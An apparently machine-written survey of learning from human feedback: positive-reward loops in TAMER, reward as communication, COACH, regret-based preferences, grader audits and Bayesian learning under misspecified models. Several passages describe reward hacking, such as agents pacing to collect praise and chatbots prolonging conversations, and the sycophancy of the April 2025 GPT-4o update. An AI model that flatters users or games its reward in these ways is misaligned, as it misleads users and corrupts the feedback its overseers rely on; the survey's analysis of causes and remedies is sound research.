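Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem and trace it to human trainers' tendency to give more reward than punishment. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone examined records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear ten lines in a game.

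Those 46 people had used TAMER, a framework Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. This amounts to using a discount factor of 0, so the agent ignores future feedback and has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect more of it.

Knox and Stone used models of 19 trainers' feedback from the car task to test higher discount factors. A reinforcement learning algorithm maximised the predicted feedback at factors from 0 to 1. All 19 cars had the worst possible result at a factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. Yet every car collected more predicted praise at a factor of 1 than at 0. The trainers had given their feedback to agents with a factor of 0, however, and might have behaved differently with agents that had higher factors.

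A second experiment removed this doubt. In it, 42 people each trained an agent live on a small grid, where the goal was at least 19 steps away. Each agent used a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Agents reached the goal less often as the factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was highly significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. After training, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop with positive total feedback. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

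With a discount factor of 0, an agent learns only which steps earn praise, so it cannot find a new route if something blocks the usual one. An agent that had learned the goal could plan around the obstacle. Both experiments also used tasks that end at a goal, the kind of task in which a loop does the most damage.

### Whether people mean praise as an incentive

Trainers might create loops by accident and remove them once they notice. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested this possibility with a virtual dog that had to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 participants rated 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also judged which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would prefer to nothing.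 By these judgements, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop worth repeating. Walking up the path and back through the garden earned the dog 1.20 on average, when the largest reward for a single move was 1.

About 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even a backward one, which neither of the researchers' two theories had predicted. The results were similar when the scale included only physical rewards and punishments, such as rubs and shocks, or only spoken ones.

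Next, participants trained one dog over several days, and it improved whatever they did. They praised the correct steps less as the dog improved, but they did not stop praising them. After two perfect days, the loop through the garden still earned 0.67. After seven, it earned about 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

In the last set of experiments, 540 people trained learners that responded to their feedback. Four of the six kinds of learner treated the feedback as reward to accumulate, while the other two treated it as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. People taught the second group the whole task. The reward accumulators learned to stay on the path, but many then walked up and down it collecting praise and never entered the house. The accumulators that were better at maximising reward tended to learn the task less well. All six kinds were able to learn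 the task from a simulated trainer that gave rewards only for reaching the house.

Participants did not reduce their praise for the early steps any more when the learner was exploiting it than when it wasn't. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. But some participants may not have understood why the dog was pacing, since they had only ten short days to find out. Under either explanation, the designer of a learner can't rely on trainers to remove the loops.

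People also seem to read punishment as a message when they receive it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing. A learner that only maximises reward would ignore a harmless punishment.

### Praise and silence as evidence

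A learner that treats praise as a message can apply Bayes' rule to it. Policy shaping, a method that Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, treats each approval or disapproval as uncertain evidence about which action is right. If a trainer judges actions correctly 80% of the time, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by four, and each disapproval divides them by four. Three approvals and one disapproval therefore raise the odds by a factor of 16. Further approvals make the learner more certain that the action is right, but they don't make the action worth more, so the learner gains nothing by going back to collect them.

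Trainers often give no feedback at all, and a learner that counts silence as a reward of 0 ignores what the silence may mean. Loftin and colleagues addressed this with a method called SABL. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes SABL as adding parameters, which the learner can estimate, for how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. The table uses two invented trainers to show why these parameters matter.

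| Trainer | Right steps praised | Wrong steps punished | What silence suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly praises | 90% | 20% | Wrong, by odds of 8 to 1 |
| Mostly punishes | 20% | 90% | Right, by odds of 8 to 1 |

One trainer stays silent after 10% of right steps and 80% of wrong ones, while another stays silent after 80% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. A learner that mistakes one trainer for the other will treat silence as evidence of a wrong step when it is evidence of a right one, or vice versa.

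Policy shaping and SABL both assume that a trainer's response to an action doesn't depend on how the learner has been behaving. But Ho's participants praised the same correct steps less as the dog they were training improved. If a learner associates silence with mistakes, it may become less confident in a step it has mastered when the trainer stops praising it.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's current policy

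MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption directly with another virtual dog. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal. The dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. Participants then rated the dog's first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

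| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse therefore praised the same step that the others criticized. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the learner's current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. If the learner nearly always takes the first, the second has an advantage of about +1, which falls to about −1 once the learner has switched to the third. Praise for the third also fades, because its advantage approaches 0 as it becomes the usual choice.

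The experiment shows that feedback depends on past behaviour, but the feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. A dog that had always taken the "alright" route and took it again was doing no worse than usual, so under the advantage its step should have scored about 0, but participants gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared the step partly with the dog's past behaviour and partly with what they wanted the dog to do.

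#### How COACH uses the feedback

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, puts the trainer's feedback in the place of the advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update. The change in the policy's parameters is

step size × feedback × gradient of log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action taken. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change improves.

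Trainers can also reward a whole sequence of actions, and COACH then applies some of the feedback to earlier steps. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH with this feature still converges under advantage feedback. The proof relies on advantages averaging zero over the actions a policy takes, so feedback on later actions adds noise but no bias to the credit for earlier ones. Feedback from a trainer who praises too much doesn't average zero, so it would give extra credit to early actions that make the task last longer, and the problem of loops could return.

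Real trainers also find it hard to express exactly how much better or worse an action was. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep neural networks, each mark is −1, 0 or 1 and indicates only a direction. This could mislead the learner about risky actions. Suppose an action turns out 1 point better than usual nine times in ten and 20 points worse the other time. Its advantage is −1.1, but a trainer who marks only whether each result was better or worse gives it an average of +0.8.

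#### A robot that unlearned

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers tried to teach it five behaviours with a ball and a cylinder. The robot learned all five with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

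They also found a case in which praise made TAMER abandon the action it had praised. The trainer first gave many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, which added up to a large number, and then taught the robot to move towards the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer gave it a single reward. TAMER had learned a high value for staying, and the single reward lowered that estimate. Under COACH, any positive reward makes the action more likely.

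This case clearly shows how the two interpretations differ. The comparison of the five behaviours is weaker evidence because the only trainer knew both algorithms and used techniques that suited COACH.

### Comparisons that reflect regret

A learner can make the same mistake with comparisons. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, the usual reward model assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and one clip shows an agent taking two steps towards its goal while the other shows it taking two steps away. Both sums are −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But the second agent has added four steps to its route, two away from the goal and two back. If people instead compare the clips by this lost reward, called regret, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 98% will prefer the first.

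Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, ask what happens when preferences follow regret but the learner assumes they follow summed reward. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better. Both models have the form

log-odds of preferring clip 1 = Σ g(clip 1) − Σ g(clip 2),

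where the sums run over the steps of each clip. Under the usual model, *g* is the reward. Under the regret model, *g* is the advantage relative to the best policy, because a clip's regret is minus the sum of these advantages. The same program therefore fits both, and if people judge by regret, it learns the advantage and the designer calls it reward.

#### When the mistake is harmless

Accumulating the learned advantages does no harm if they are exact. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by taking a best action every time, whatever the discount factor. The agent may even learn faster than it would from the true reward, because each score already reflects the later consequences of an action. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, agents also learned faster with advantages estimated from 100,000 artificial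 comparisons.

Comparisons of equally long clips determine *g* only up to a constant. In the robot example, marks of 0 and −1.5 produce the same comparisons as marks of +1 and −0.5, yet a robot that accumulates the first set arrives, while one that accumulates the second paces forever. The agent avoids ending the task if some loop has a positive total, but if every loop has a negative total, it ends the task even when continuing would be better.

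Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 grids. They compared an agent that accumulated the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the prediction was right about which did better in 73 of them. The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these simulations, but the grids were small and the artificial raters followed the regret model.

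One remedy is to let clips continue past the end of the task, with steps that are known to have a reward of 0. Comparisons that include such steps help determine the constant. In the experiments, these comparisons moved the highest score in each state closer to 0 but not all the way. Shifting the scores so that the maximum is exactly 0 would be more direct, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the best policy if people do judge by summed reward.

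#### Chatbots and long conversations

Chatbot training usually treats each reply as a separate decision, equivalent to a discount factor of 0, even though a conversation can have many turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward but correct if it is an advantage, because the agent should then pick the highest-scoring reply. This interpretation relies on the strong assumption that raters foresee how the rest of the conversation would go.

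The arbitrary constant would matter again if such scores were added up over a conversation. Suppose a reply that solves the user's problem scores 3 and a partial answer scores 2. Three partial answers would total 6, so a chatbot that maximised the total would prolong the conversation. If 3 were subtracted from every score, it would solve the problem immediately, although both sets of scores fit the raters' comparisons equally well.

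### Approval in the GPT-4o update

Choosing the most praised action worked for the robot because its trainer knew the way to the goal. A chatbot's user may not know which answer is right, so the reply that users approve of most can be wrong. This was part of the problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, described in the first section, which made the chatbot flatter its users and reinforce their doubts and anger.

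OpenAI names user ratings as one of several possible causes of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave the simpler explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

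The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it, but a test based on approval can't show that approval is a poor guide, and no other test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of users' positive response.

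How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI did not state how heavily it weighted them or report what happened when it trained the same model without them. The rating signal might have done little damage if the main signal had kept its full influence.

Other research from 2025 and 2026 makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a preference for validating answers, but it varied too much between sets of comparisons to infer how strong it was among ChatGPT's users. When Han and colleagues trained with users' heart reactions, they relied on a safety reward that had much the same role as OpenAI's main signal.

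OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, the opposite of TAMER's remedy, which was to look only at immediate feedback. TAMER's trainers had already considered the later steps when they gave praise, but a user who enjoys being agreed with may not have considered the downsides of acting on the answer. Later feedback could reveal those downsides. It could also introduce errors, since people may stay satisfied with bad advice or credit the chatbot for results it did not cause.

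### Learning what the signal means

All the learners so far started with a fixed idea of which signals were good. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) drops this assumption. In each round, the learner sees a situation, takes an action and receives feedback, such as an image or a gesture, represented as a list of numbers. Each round also has a reward of 0 or 1, which the learner never sees. It must work out which feedback indicates success while it learns what to do.

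Suppose a robot can respond to each situation in four ways, one of which is right. Its user raises a hand after a right response and folds their arms after a wrong one, but the robot doesn't know what the gestures mean. If it responds at random, it sees a raised hand 25% of the time. With practice, it can learn to produce either gesture every time. It can't tell from its records alone which to aim for, because they would fit equally well if the gestures' meanings were swapped. It needs outside information. For example, if it knows that random responses are usually wrong, it can conclude that the gesture it sees less often when responding at random means success.

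A robot that learns from a user's gesture, such as a raised hand, also needs to know that the gesture reflects success and not something else. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the reward is known, the situation and the action provide no further information about the feedback. Without this assumption, the robot could mistake moving its arm for success if the user also raised a hand whenever the arm moved.

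*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the assumption by letting the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward. For example, people may well respond differently to a successful joke than to a successful repair. The learner must then work out what the signals mean for each action separately, so it needs more information to tell success from failure. The paper still assumes that the situation affects the feedback only through the reward and the action.

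Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, turn the original assumption into a training objective. Their learner fits a decoder, a function that estimates the reward from the feedback. The objective includes the conditional mutual information between the feedback and the situation and action, which measures how strongly the feedback still depends on the situation and action once the decoded reward is known. If the decoder is right and the assumption holds, this quantity is zero. A decoder that assigned every signal the same reward would leave it above zero, because the feedback would still depend on what the robot had done. Hu and colleagues report better results than the existing algorithm in several simulated settings. But a decoder that swapped success and failure would also bring the quantity to zero, so the learner still needs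 outside information about which outcome is success.

Feedback from several of the people in this section would violate conditional independence. Chatbot users who click more often when an answer agrees with them are responding to something other than its quality. The participants who trained the "bad" and "good" dogs gave different marks to the same step in the same place, because they remembered what the dog had done before. A learner that uses only the current situation could not represent that difference.

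## How a learner can detect and limit a misreading

The trainers who gave the same step different marks left a pattern in their ratings that a model based only on the current situation cannot reproduce. A learner can look for such patterns with a predictive check, in which it simulates feedback from its fitted model many times and compares a feature of the simulated feedback, such as its average, with the same feature of the real feedback. If the real value lies far outside the simulated range, the model is wrong about that feature.

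### Checking predictions against feedback

The one-parameter learner in Xu and colleagues' account of sycophancy predicts an approval rate of θ for agreeing and 1 − θ for correcting. If the chatbot gives 100 answers of each kind, the model predicts 100 approvals in total, whatever θ is. Suppose users approve of 60 agreeing answers and 80 corrections. The best fit is θ = 0.4, which predicts 40 and 60, and about 95% of simulations with that value would give a total between 86 and 114. The actual total is 140, so the model fails the check.

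The check works only if some of the answers are corrections, but it doesn't need many. If 20 of the 200 answers are corrections, 16 of them win approval, and the approval rate for agreeing is still 60%, the best-fitting model predicts 44% approval for corrections. Under that model, the chance of 16 or more approvals would be about 0.1%. If there were only 10 corrections and 8 won approval, the corresponding chance would be about 2%.

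The approval lost through this exploration depends on the true rates. Here corrections win more approval, so trying them loses none. If the true approval rates were 70% for agreeing and 40% for correcting, 20 corrections would lose 6 approvals on average. The check would also usually miss the error, because 100 answers of each kind would win about 110 approvals, which is within the simulated range. But the wrong model would still lead the learner to the action that wins more approval.

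Economists call a model over-identified when it has fewer parameters than facts to explain. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) points out that if such a model is wrong, different ways of fitting it estimate different quantities. In the example, the agreeing answers alone give θ = 0.6, the corrections alone give 0.2, and all the answers together give 0.4. The paper reviews recent articles in the *American Economic Review* that fit models to several averages at once, and finds little formal testing of whether the models are correct.

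The usual remedy for a model that fails a check is to enlarge it until someone can defend it as correct. The econometrician Timothy Armstrong (2025) finds that much of the statistical work on wrong models relies on this approach. Here, it would be enough to give each kind of answer its own approval rate, but the data may not determine the extra parameters. For example, if a grader passes 42% of answers and each of its two error rates could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 17% to 60%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting a precise 42%, but more grades from the same grader would not narrow it.

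### Audits and known answers

The grader's errors don't worsen the fit, so finding them requires evidence from another source. The most direct source is an audit, in which experts recheck a random sample of answers. The table shows what they would learn from finding that 10% of the marks were wrong.

| Answers checked | Wrong marks found | 95% interval for the error rate | Work at five minutes each |
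| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5 | 4% to 21% | 4 hours |
| 200 | 20 | 7% to 15% | 17 hours |
| 800 | 80 | 8% to 12% | 67 hours |
| 3,200 | 320 | 9% to 11% | 267 hours |

An audit of 200 answers can therefore rule out an error rate of 1% or 30%, but it cannot distinguish 8% from 14%. Halving the width of the interval requires auditing about four times as many answers.

The auditors' own mistakes distort the result. If the grader is wrong about 10% of answers and the experts are independently wrong about 5%, they will disagree on

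0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14,

or 28 answers out of 200. Someone who treated the experts as infallible would overestimate the grader's error rate by 4 points.

The formulas that correct for known grader errors also need separate error rates for right and wrong answers. Suppose 150 of the 200 answers are right and the grader fails 15 of them, while it passes 5 of the 50 wrong ones. Both error rates are 10%, but the interval for the wrong answers is wide, from 4% to 21%, because it is based on only 50 cases.

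A random sample can also miss errors in a rare kind of answer. In an earlier example, 5% of a chatbot's answers were elaborate, half of those were wrong, and the grader passed 30% of the wrong ones. A random audit of 200 answers would have about a 22% chance of including none of these wrongly passed answers. If the auditors instead took 100 elaborate and 100 plain answers, they would find about 15 wrongly passed elaborate answers and no errors among the plain ones. To divide the sample this way, they must already suspect that style affects the grader's accuracy. They also need to repeat the audit during training, as the mix of answers changes.

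Questions with known answers can measure a bias in human raters. In the earlier example, raters added a bonus of 1 for agreement on the Bradley–Terry scale, so an agreeing answer scored 0.5 higher than a correction that was really 0.5 better. If the designers add 200 pairs of answers that experts consider equally good, with only one answer in each pair agreeing with the user, the raters will choose the agreeing answer about 146 times. The log-odds of 146 to 54 are about 1, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.3. Subtracting any bonus in this range from the agreeing answer's score ranks the correction first. This works only if raters give the same bonus on the added pairs as on ordinary ones, and they may not if they recognise the test.

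A different kind of feedback can also help detect a misreading if its errors have a different cause. For a chatbot that writes code, designers could compare users' ratings with unit test results. A conflict would show that at least one signal is misleading about the program's quality, although the two could also agree because both missed the same fault.

### When no available reward explains the person

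A robot that learns from people usually has a fixed set of possible rewards. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) criticises methods that assume the set contains the correct reward. In the paper, a robot arm with seven joints estimates how well its possible rewards explain what a person does, and relies less on that person's input when none of them explains it well.

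The Boltzmann choice rule offers a simple way to do this. The robot treats the consistency parameter β as unknown and updates its belief about β and the reward together:

P(reward, β | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward, β) · P(reward, β).

Suppose a person can push a robot's arm left, right, up or down. The robot considers two possible rewards. One gives 1 for a downward push, the other gives 1 for an upward push, and each gives 0 for all other directions. The person actually wants to keep the arm away from a laptop and pushes it left, left and down. Both rewards explain the pushes to the left equally badly, so a robot that fixes β at 3 learns only from the downward push and becomes 95% sure that the person wants the arm low.

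Now suppose the robot initially considers β equally likely to be 3 or 0, where 0 means that the person pushes at random. After the three pushes, the probability that β = 0 rises to 95%, and belief in the "low" reward is 52%, barely above the initial 50%. When the model is right, this precaution makes the robot only slightly less confident. If the person had pushed down three times, the robot would have been 98% sure of the "low" reward, compared with over 99.9% if β were fixed at 3.

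A low estimate of β limits the damage, but the robot still doesn't know what the person wants. Someone who consistently avoids a laptop looks random to a robot that doesn't consider a reward for avoiding laptops. The method also fails if a wrong reward happens to explain the pushes well. If the person pushed the arm down three times to avoid a lamp, the robot would confidently conclude that the person wants the arm low.

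### Giving the data less weight

A learner can also become less certain in general, without identifying a particular misfit. Tempered Bayesian updating raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

new belief ∝ old belief × (likelihood of the observation)^η.

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. In an earlier example, 100 test questions multiplied the odds of a 10% error rate over a 5% rate by 24 million. At η = 0.5 they would multiply those odds by about 4,900.

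For the learner that assumed a standard deviation of 1 when the true value was 3, η = 1/9 would give its interval the right width. If the assumption had been correct, the same η would have made the interval three times too wide, and the learner would have needed nine times as much data to reach the same certainty.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data with SafeBayes, a method they proposed to remedy the inconsistency they had found. For each of several values of η, SafeBayes goes through the observations in order and computes the average loss from predicting each one with a single model drawn at random from the tempered belief, based only on earlier observations. It then uses the η with the lowest total loss. Because the loss is computed for single models, a mixture gains no advantage from predictions that none of its members could make.

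*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that tempering leads to the same best-fitting model as Bayes' rule. If a learner allows error rates of at most 10% and the real rate is 30%, a tempered learner will still become certain that the rate is 10%, but more slowly.

#### Moving only part of the way

Bervoets and colleagues study a more cautious rule, which moves belief only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

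new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update.

The weight γ shrinks as data accumulate, for example as 1/*n*, but slowly enough that the learner never stops learning. Suppose a learner thinks that a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time and considers both equally likely. After one head, Bayes' rule raises its belief in the first possibility from 50% to 75%. With γ = 0.1, the belief rises only to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 75% = 52.5%.

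They prove that this learner's predictions converge to the best mixture of its models, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the best single model. If the real rate is two thirds, the Bayesian ends up predicting 75% heads. The cautious learner ends up with a belief of five sixths in the 75% model, and therefore predicts

5/6 × 0.75 + 1/6 × 0.25 = 2/3.

In Berk's fair-coin example, a Bayesian swings forever between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other, while the cautious learner splits its belief evenly and correctly predicts 50%. The theorem assumes that the set of models is finite and that the learner's actions do not affect the data. The rule gives no advantage when mixing models produces no new predictions. For example, no mixture of error rates up to 10% can predict a rate of 30%.

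Better predictions of a signal do not always lead to better conclusions about what it means. Suppose a user raises a hand after two thirds of right responses and one third of wrong ones, but a robot assumes the rates are 10% and 90%. If the response is right, a Bayesian robot becomes certain that the response is wrong. The cautious robot's belief that the response is right settles at 7/24, or 29%. This is closer to the truth, but the robot would still choose another response if it kept only those it believed were right with more than 50% probability. If the assumed rates were 90% and 10% instead, the Bayesian robot would become certain that the response is right, and the cautious robot would be only 71% sure.

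Bervoets and colleagues suggest that the rule could also be used to test the model. If the learner's models all make different predictions and one of them is correct, belief must end up entirely on that one. So a belief that stays divided, like the five sixths above, indicates that all the models are wrong. The researchers leave open how much data this test would need.

### When a learner would switch models

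All these learners keep the same set of hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo describe research on how people choose between sets of hypotheses as an emerging strand of the theory. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a learner that starts with one model and compares it with a rival. The learner calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival divided by their probability under the initial model, with each probability averaged over that model's prior. It switches to the rival when this factor exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 20, and switches back if the factor falls below 1/20.

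Suppose a chatbot uses the one-parameter model of approval, and the rival model has a separate rate for each kind of answer. Both models start with uniform priors, and the approval rates are 60% for agreeing and 80% for correcting. After 200 agreeing answers, the Bayes factor is 1, because both models make the same predictions about agreement. If 10 of the 200 answers were corrections, the factor would be about 7, and if 20 were, it would be about 95. The chatbot would switch to the rival only in the last case, and it would make those corrections only if it explored.

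Ba proves that, under a suitable prior, a wrong model with a stable self-confirming equilibrium has some chance of surviving forever against any rival, including the true model. In such an equilibrium, the model correctly predicts the results of the actions the learner takes. Without one, the model cannot survive against at least one slightly different rival, however high the threshold for switching. That rival is slightly better, so it gains a little evidence with each observation, and the total eventually passes any threshold.

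Her example is an artist who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Average sales are effort plus talent, multiplied by demand, and an effort of *a* costs *a*(*a* + 0.5). His true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1. An artist who is certain that his talent is 0 sees sales of 4 at an effort of 1 and concludes that demand is 4, which makes an effort of 2 look best. At that effort he sees sales of 6, concludes that demand is 3, and goes back to 1. No single level of demand explains both results, so he eventually abandons his model for a correct one.

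An artist who is certain that his talent is 2 cuts his effort, like the person in an earlier section who overrated her ability, and eventually makes none. His sales then average 2, which is what he expects if demand is 1, and at that demand no effort is worth making. Overconfidence can therefore last, unlike underconfidence, which corrects itself.

The prior also affects whether the overconfident model survives. Suppose the artist makes no effort from the start and initially gives a probability of *w* to a demand of 1. The data are then at least *w* times as probable under his model as under the truth, so the Bayes factor of the truth against his model can't exceed 1/*w*. With a threshold of 20, he will never switch to the truth if *w* is above 5%. A simple wrong model that concentrates its prior on a few values can therefore be harder to displace than a complex correct model that spreads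 its prior widely. Lowering the threshold makes it easier to abandon a wrong model, but also to drop a correct one because of noise.

### Why a better fit can lead to worse actions

In Lanzani (2025), *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, a learner can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. Each bet wins or loses 1. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the learner considers only two models, which put the chance of heads at 90% and 40%. The 40% model fits better, with a KL divergence of 0.08 compared with 0.31, so the learner bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss. With the 90% model, it would have bet on heads and won an average of 0.2. The better-fitting model leads to the worse bet because fit measures errors in probability, while the choice of bet depends only on whether the predicted chance of heads is above or below 50%.

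*Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) examines what happens when a few members of a population adopt a larger model that includes the old one. The new model spreads if it leads to better actions, whether or not it fits the data better. An error survives every such change if the old model correctly predicts the results of the actions it leads to. It can also survive because a partial improvement to the model leads to worse actions.

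Their seller is the monopolist from an earlier section, who in equilibrium charges a price of 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and expects the same revenue from a price of 10. Nearly all the data come from the low price, where sales average 34 but the model predicts only 33.3. A slightly larger model therefore raises its estimate of overall demand. Each extra predicted sale adds 2 to expected revenue at the low price but 10 at the high price, so the high price looks better, although it actually brings in only 20. If the low price appeared in less than 97% of periods, the larger model would mainly correct its estimate of how steeply sales fall as the price rises, and the seller would choose the low price.

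A larger change to the learner's model can overcorrect. Fudenberg and Lanzani describe a worker who treats a progressive tax as a fixed rate and chooses an effort of 5, when 4 would be best. If the worker switches to a model in which the rate can rise with income, the data still come mostly from incomes near the point where the higher rate begins. The worker therefore concludes that the rate rises steeply everywhere and cuts effort to 3. The average payoff is about 2.8 at the best effort, 2.6 with the old model and 2.5 with the new one.

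*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that in games, a wrong model can outperform the correct one because it changes how other players respond. High rewards therefore don't prove that a learner's model is accurate.

### Learners that suspect their own model

Lanzani's alternative to switching is for the learner to keep its model but guard against errors in it. For each model *q*, the learner values an action at

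min over p of [average reward under p + KL(p, q) / λ].

For each of its models, the learner considers the least favourable distribution *p*, with a penalty for moving far from the model, and then averages the resulting values. λ measures its concern about misspecification. When λ is close to zero, the learner trusts its models, and a larger λ makes it consider worse possibilities.

The learner's level of concern, λ, depends on how well its own best model fits the data. The learner calculates how much better the best unrestricted description explains the data than that model does, in log-probability per observation, and divides the difference by a constant *c* to get λ. In the betting example, the difference tends to 0.08. With *c* = 0.1, λ is about 0.8 and the value of betting on tails falls from 0.2 to −0.19, so the learner doesn't bet. It avoids losing 0.2 per toss but gives up the 0.2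 it could have won by betting on heads. With *c* above 0.2, λ would be too small to stop the learner from betting on tails.

If one of the learner's models is correct, the advantage per observation shrinks to zero and the caution disappears. Lanzani proves that for any chosen margin, some *c* brings the learner within that margin of the payoff it could guarantee itself, and of the best payoff if its model is correct. The proof covers problems where the same model fits best whatever the learner does, which excludes many bandits. A rule that reacts much less to misfit can produce the same bad actions as ordinary Bayesian learning, and one that reacts much more can leave the learner permanently preparing for the worst case.

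This concern cannot reveal a misreading that leaves the fit intact, such as taking a faulty grader's marks at face value.

When a learner's models predict the results of some actions better than others, the learner may never settle on one action. Lanzani applies this to a central bank whose models predict the results of a conservative policy well but those of a more aggressive policy badly. While the bank follows the conservative policy, its concern about its models falls, and it eventually tries the aggressive one. Its concern then rises again because the models predict badly, and it returns to the conservative policy.
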